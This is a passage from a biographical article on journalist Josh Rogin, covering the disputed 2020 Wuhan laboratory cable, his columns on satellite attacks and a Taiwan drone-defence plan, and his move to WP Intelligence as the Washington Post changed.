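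The virologist Angela Rasmussen made this objection in April 2020, based only on the quotations, and repeated it when the text came out. She wrote on Twitter that the diplomats had expressed no concern about the institute's research and had presented it as a success, even though the laboratory was starting up more slowly than they had hoped.

Judging by the released text, she was right about the research. She was less persuasive if she meant that the diplomats had no safety concern. A laboratory for the deadliest pathogens has a safety problem if it lacks people trained to run it safely, even if the diplomats mentioned the shortage to explain why so little work was getting done. But the shortage was in the BSL-4 laboratory, and the institute was studying its bat coronaviruses at lower levels of containment. Rogin put the shortage next to the bat research, which let readers assume that the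 untrained staff were handling the bat viruses.

Rogin replied in a series of tweets in July 2020, saying that in the blacked-out parts the diplomats had criticised the Chinese government's oversight and warned of an outbreak starting at the laboratory. An employee of Xinhua, China's state news agency, doubted him in the newsletter Pekingnology. In *Josh Rogin's WashPo column & book misrepresents a U.S. diplomatic cable*, the employee asked why Trump's State Department would hide material that embarrassed China, and why Rogin had not quoted such damning lines in April. The employee also pointed out that the passages Rogin posted referred twice to the lead scientist, Shi Zhengli, as "Professor Zheng".

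The codes on the released copy resolve the first of these doubts. They refer to the legal exemptions for internal deliberation and personal privacy, which have nothing to do with protecting China. An American campaign group later obtained the whole cable and found that Rogin's tweets were genuine, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Wuhan lab denied BSL4 access for SARS work without clear reasoning*.

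The restored text supports Rogin on oversight. Chinese health officials had refused to let Shi use the BSL-4 laboratory for work on SARS, without giving a reason. The diplomats found it "interesting" that her colleagues could still study SARS-like viruses from bats. They also thought China would probably need more technical help from abroad. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told U.S. Right to Know that Shi's request could mean she saw an increased risk in her experiments. The cable gives no details of those experiments, so this is a guess. None of the restored lines that the group quotes is an explicit warning that the institute's research might start an outbreak.

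The part CNN quoted from the second cable, dated April 2018, adds little support for the column. In it, a French official said French experts had given the laboratory biosafety training and would continue to do so.

Rogin returned to the episode in an extract from his book that Politico published in March 2021. He relied on the diplomats' recollections rather than quoting more of the cable, though most of it was public by then. According to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Diplomat Who Warned About Wuhan Lab Years Ago*, one unnamed diplomat told him "We were trying to warn that that lab was a serious danger" and regretted not having done more. A person involved in the warning knows what it was meant to convey, and officials often write more mildly than they feel. But the diplomat was speaking three years later, after a pandemic had begun in the same city, and hindsight could easily have made the warning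 seem stronger than it was.

Even a clear warning in 2018 would not have shown where the virus came from. US agencies were still divided in early 2025, when the CIA joined the FBI and the Energy Department in favouring a laboratory-related origin, though with low confidence. Other agencies leaned towards natural spread from animals. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released documents that she said showed Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious disease official, had influenced the agencies' assessments, according to IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026).

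## Chip controls, artificial intelligence and WP Intelligence, 2021 to 2026

Rogin kept writing his Post column after *Chaos Under Heaven* came out in March 2021. Limited searches found no statement by him on the chip controls of October 2022, limits on American investment in China, the TikTok law, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek or sales of Nvidia's chips to China. This is only weak evidence that he made none, because much of his work is behind a paywall. Two of his columns from these years dealt with military technology, and in both he relied on named senior American officers.

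### Satellites and drones

In November 2021 Rogin interviewed General David Thompson, then the second-ranking officer of the US Space Force. Thompson told him that China and Russia were attacking American satellites every day with lasers, radio jammers and cyber attacks. The attacks he described were mostly reversible, meaning a satellite could work again once they stopped.

The word "attack" therefore covers a wide range of acts. A jammed signal may be a nuisance or a rehearsal for war, and a daily count does not distinguish between them. Thompson also had an institutional interest in the threat, because his service was less than two years old and competing for money. InoSMI's *Джош Рогин*, Rogin's author page on a Russian site that translates the foreign press, lists the column under a distorted headline about frightened American intelligence services, although Thompson was a military commander.

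In June 2024 Rogin reported on a plan to defend Taiwan with drones. Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of the US Indo-Pacific Command, told him he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned "hellscape" if China invaded. Thousands of drones in the air, on the water and below it would attack the Chinese fleet as it crossed. The drones would delay the fleet for about a month while American, Taiwanese and allied forces prepared a fuller response.

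Rogin presented the plan as an answer to a Chinese strategy of winning a short war over Taiwan before other countries could act. If Chinese leaders expect a month of heavy losses at sea, a quick victory looks less likely and an invasion less attractive. The argument depends on the United States having enough drones near Taiwan before the fighting starts. China can also build many drones and use them in the same waters.

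Paparo had good reason to publicise the idea, because a plan deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. He kept the capabilities secret, so Rogin's readers could not judge whether the admiral had the means to carry it out.

### From columnist to analyst

Rogin's move to WP Intelligence changed his audience to paying subscribers, who receive its briefings on global security, artificial intelligence and technology. While a columnist tries to persuade the public, professional subscribers are more likely to want to know what a government will do next and how it will affect their organisation, whether or not they approve.

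The service's subjects overlap closely on export controls. One of its briefings in March 2026 examined the demand for computing power from AI inference (running a trained model to answer users' requests) and what this demand meant for American export rules and national security. CSET's *AI & Tech Brief* (2026) notes that the briefing drew on Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. The briefing's subject falls within Rogin's field, but this alone does not show that it was his work.

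Paying readers have a strong incentive to notice a bad forecast, particularly if they have acted on it. Outsiders, however, have less chance to check the reasoning in a briefing with a small paid readership than in a public column. Critics could compare Rogin's 2020 column on the Wuhan laboratory with the diplomatic cable because the column was public and the State Department later released the cable.

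His move came during a turbulent period for the Post. In February 2025 its owner, Jeff Bezos, announced that the opinion section would defend personal liberties and free markets and leave opposing views to other publications. David Shipley, the section's editor, resigned. He had run Bloomberg View when Rogin joined it in 2014.

Later that year the Post fired Karen Attiah, a former editor of Global Opinions, over a social media post after the killing of conservative activist Charlie Kirk. She had worked at the newspaper for more than a decade, according to WTOP News' *Post columnist ‘had to fight back’ after being fired for Charlie Kirk* (2026). In February 2026 the Post laid off about a third of its staff and reduced its foreign coverage.

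The layoffs cannot explain Rogin's change of job, because the Global Taiwan Institute's biography already listed his WP Intelligence post in August 2025. Bezos's announcement came early enough to have influenced the move, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

### His current position

Rogin was still in his analyst job in June 2026, according to the McCain Institute's profile. Both biographies also say he "has served" as a Post columnist since 2016, but that wording doesn't make clear whether the column had ended.

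He still writes under the Post's name. On 6 October 2026, InoSMI published a Russian translation of his article on Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and credited it to The Washington Post. The translation's headline, Rogin (2026), *Стубб — лучший друг Трампа. За игрой в гольф они решают глобальные вопросы*, means "Stubb is Trump's best friend. They settle global questions over golf". The page also has a plainer title about Stubb's views on Europe's future and Trump, which may be closer to the English original.

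Rogin based the article on an interview with Stubb during the UN General Assembly in September and also quoted an outside expert on Europe. The article is similar in form to his earlier reported columns. InoSMI's credit does not show whether the Post published it for general readers or for WP Intelligence subscribers, so it is unclear whether he still appears regularly in the newspaper.

*The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (Dent, 2026) describes Jensen Huang resigning as Nvidia's chief executive and the Commerce Department then announcing new export controls on AI and semiconductors. These events are unconfirmed, and the passage may describe a hypothetical scenario. No comment by Rogin on this account has come to light.
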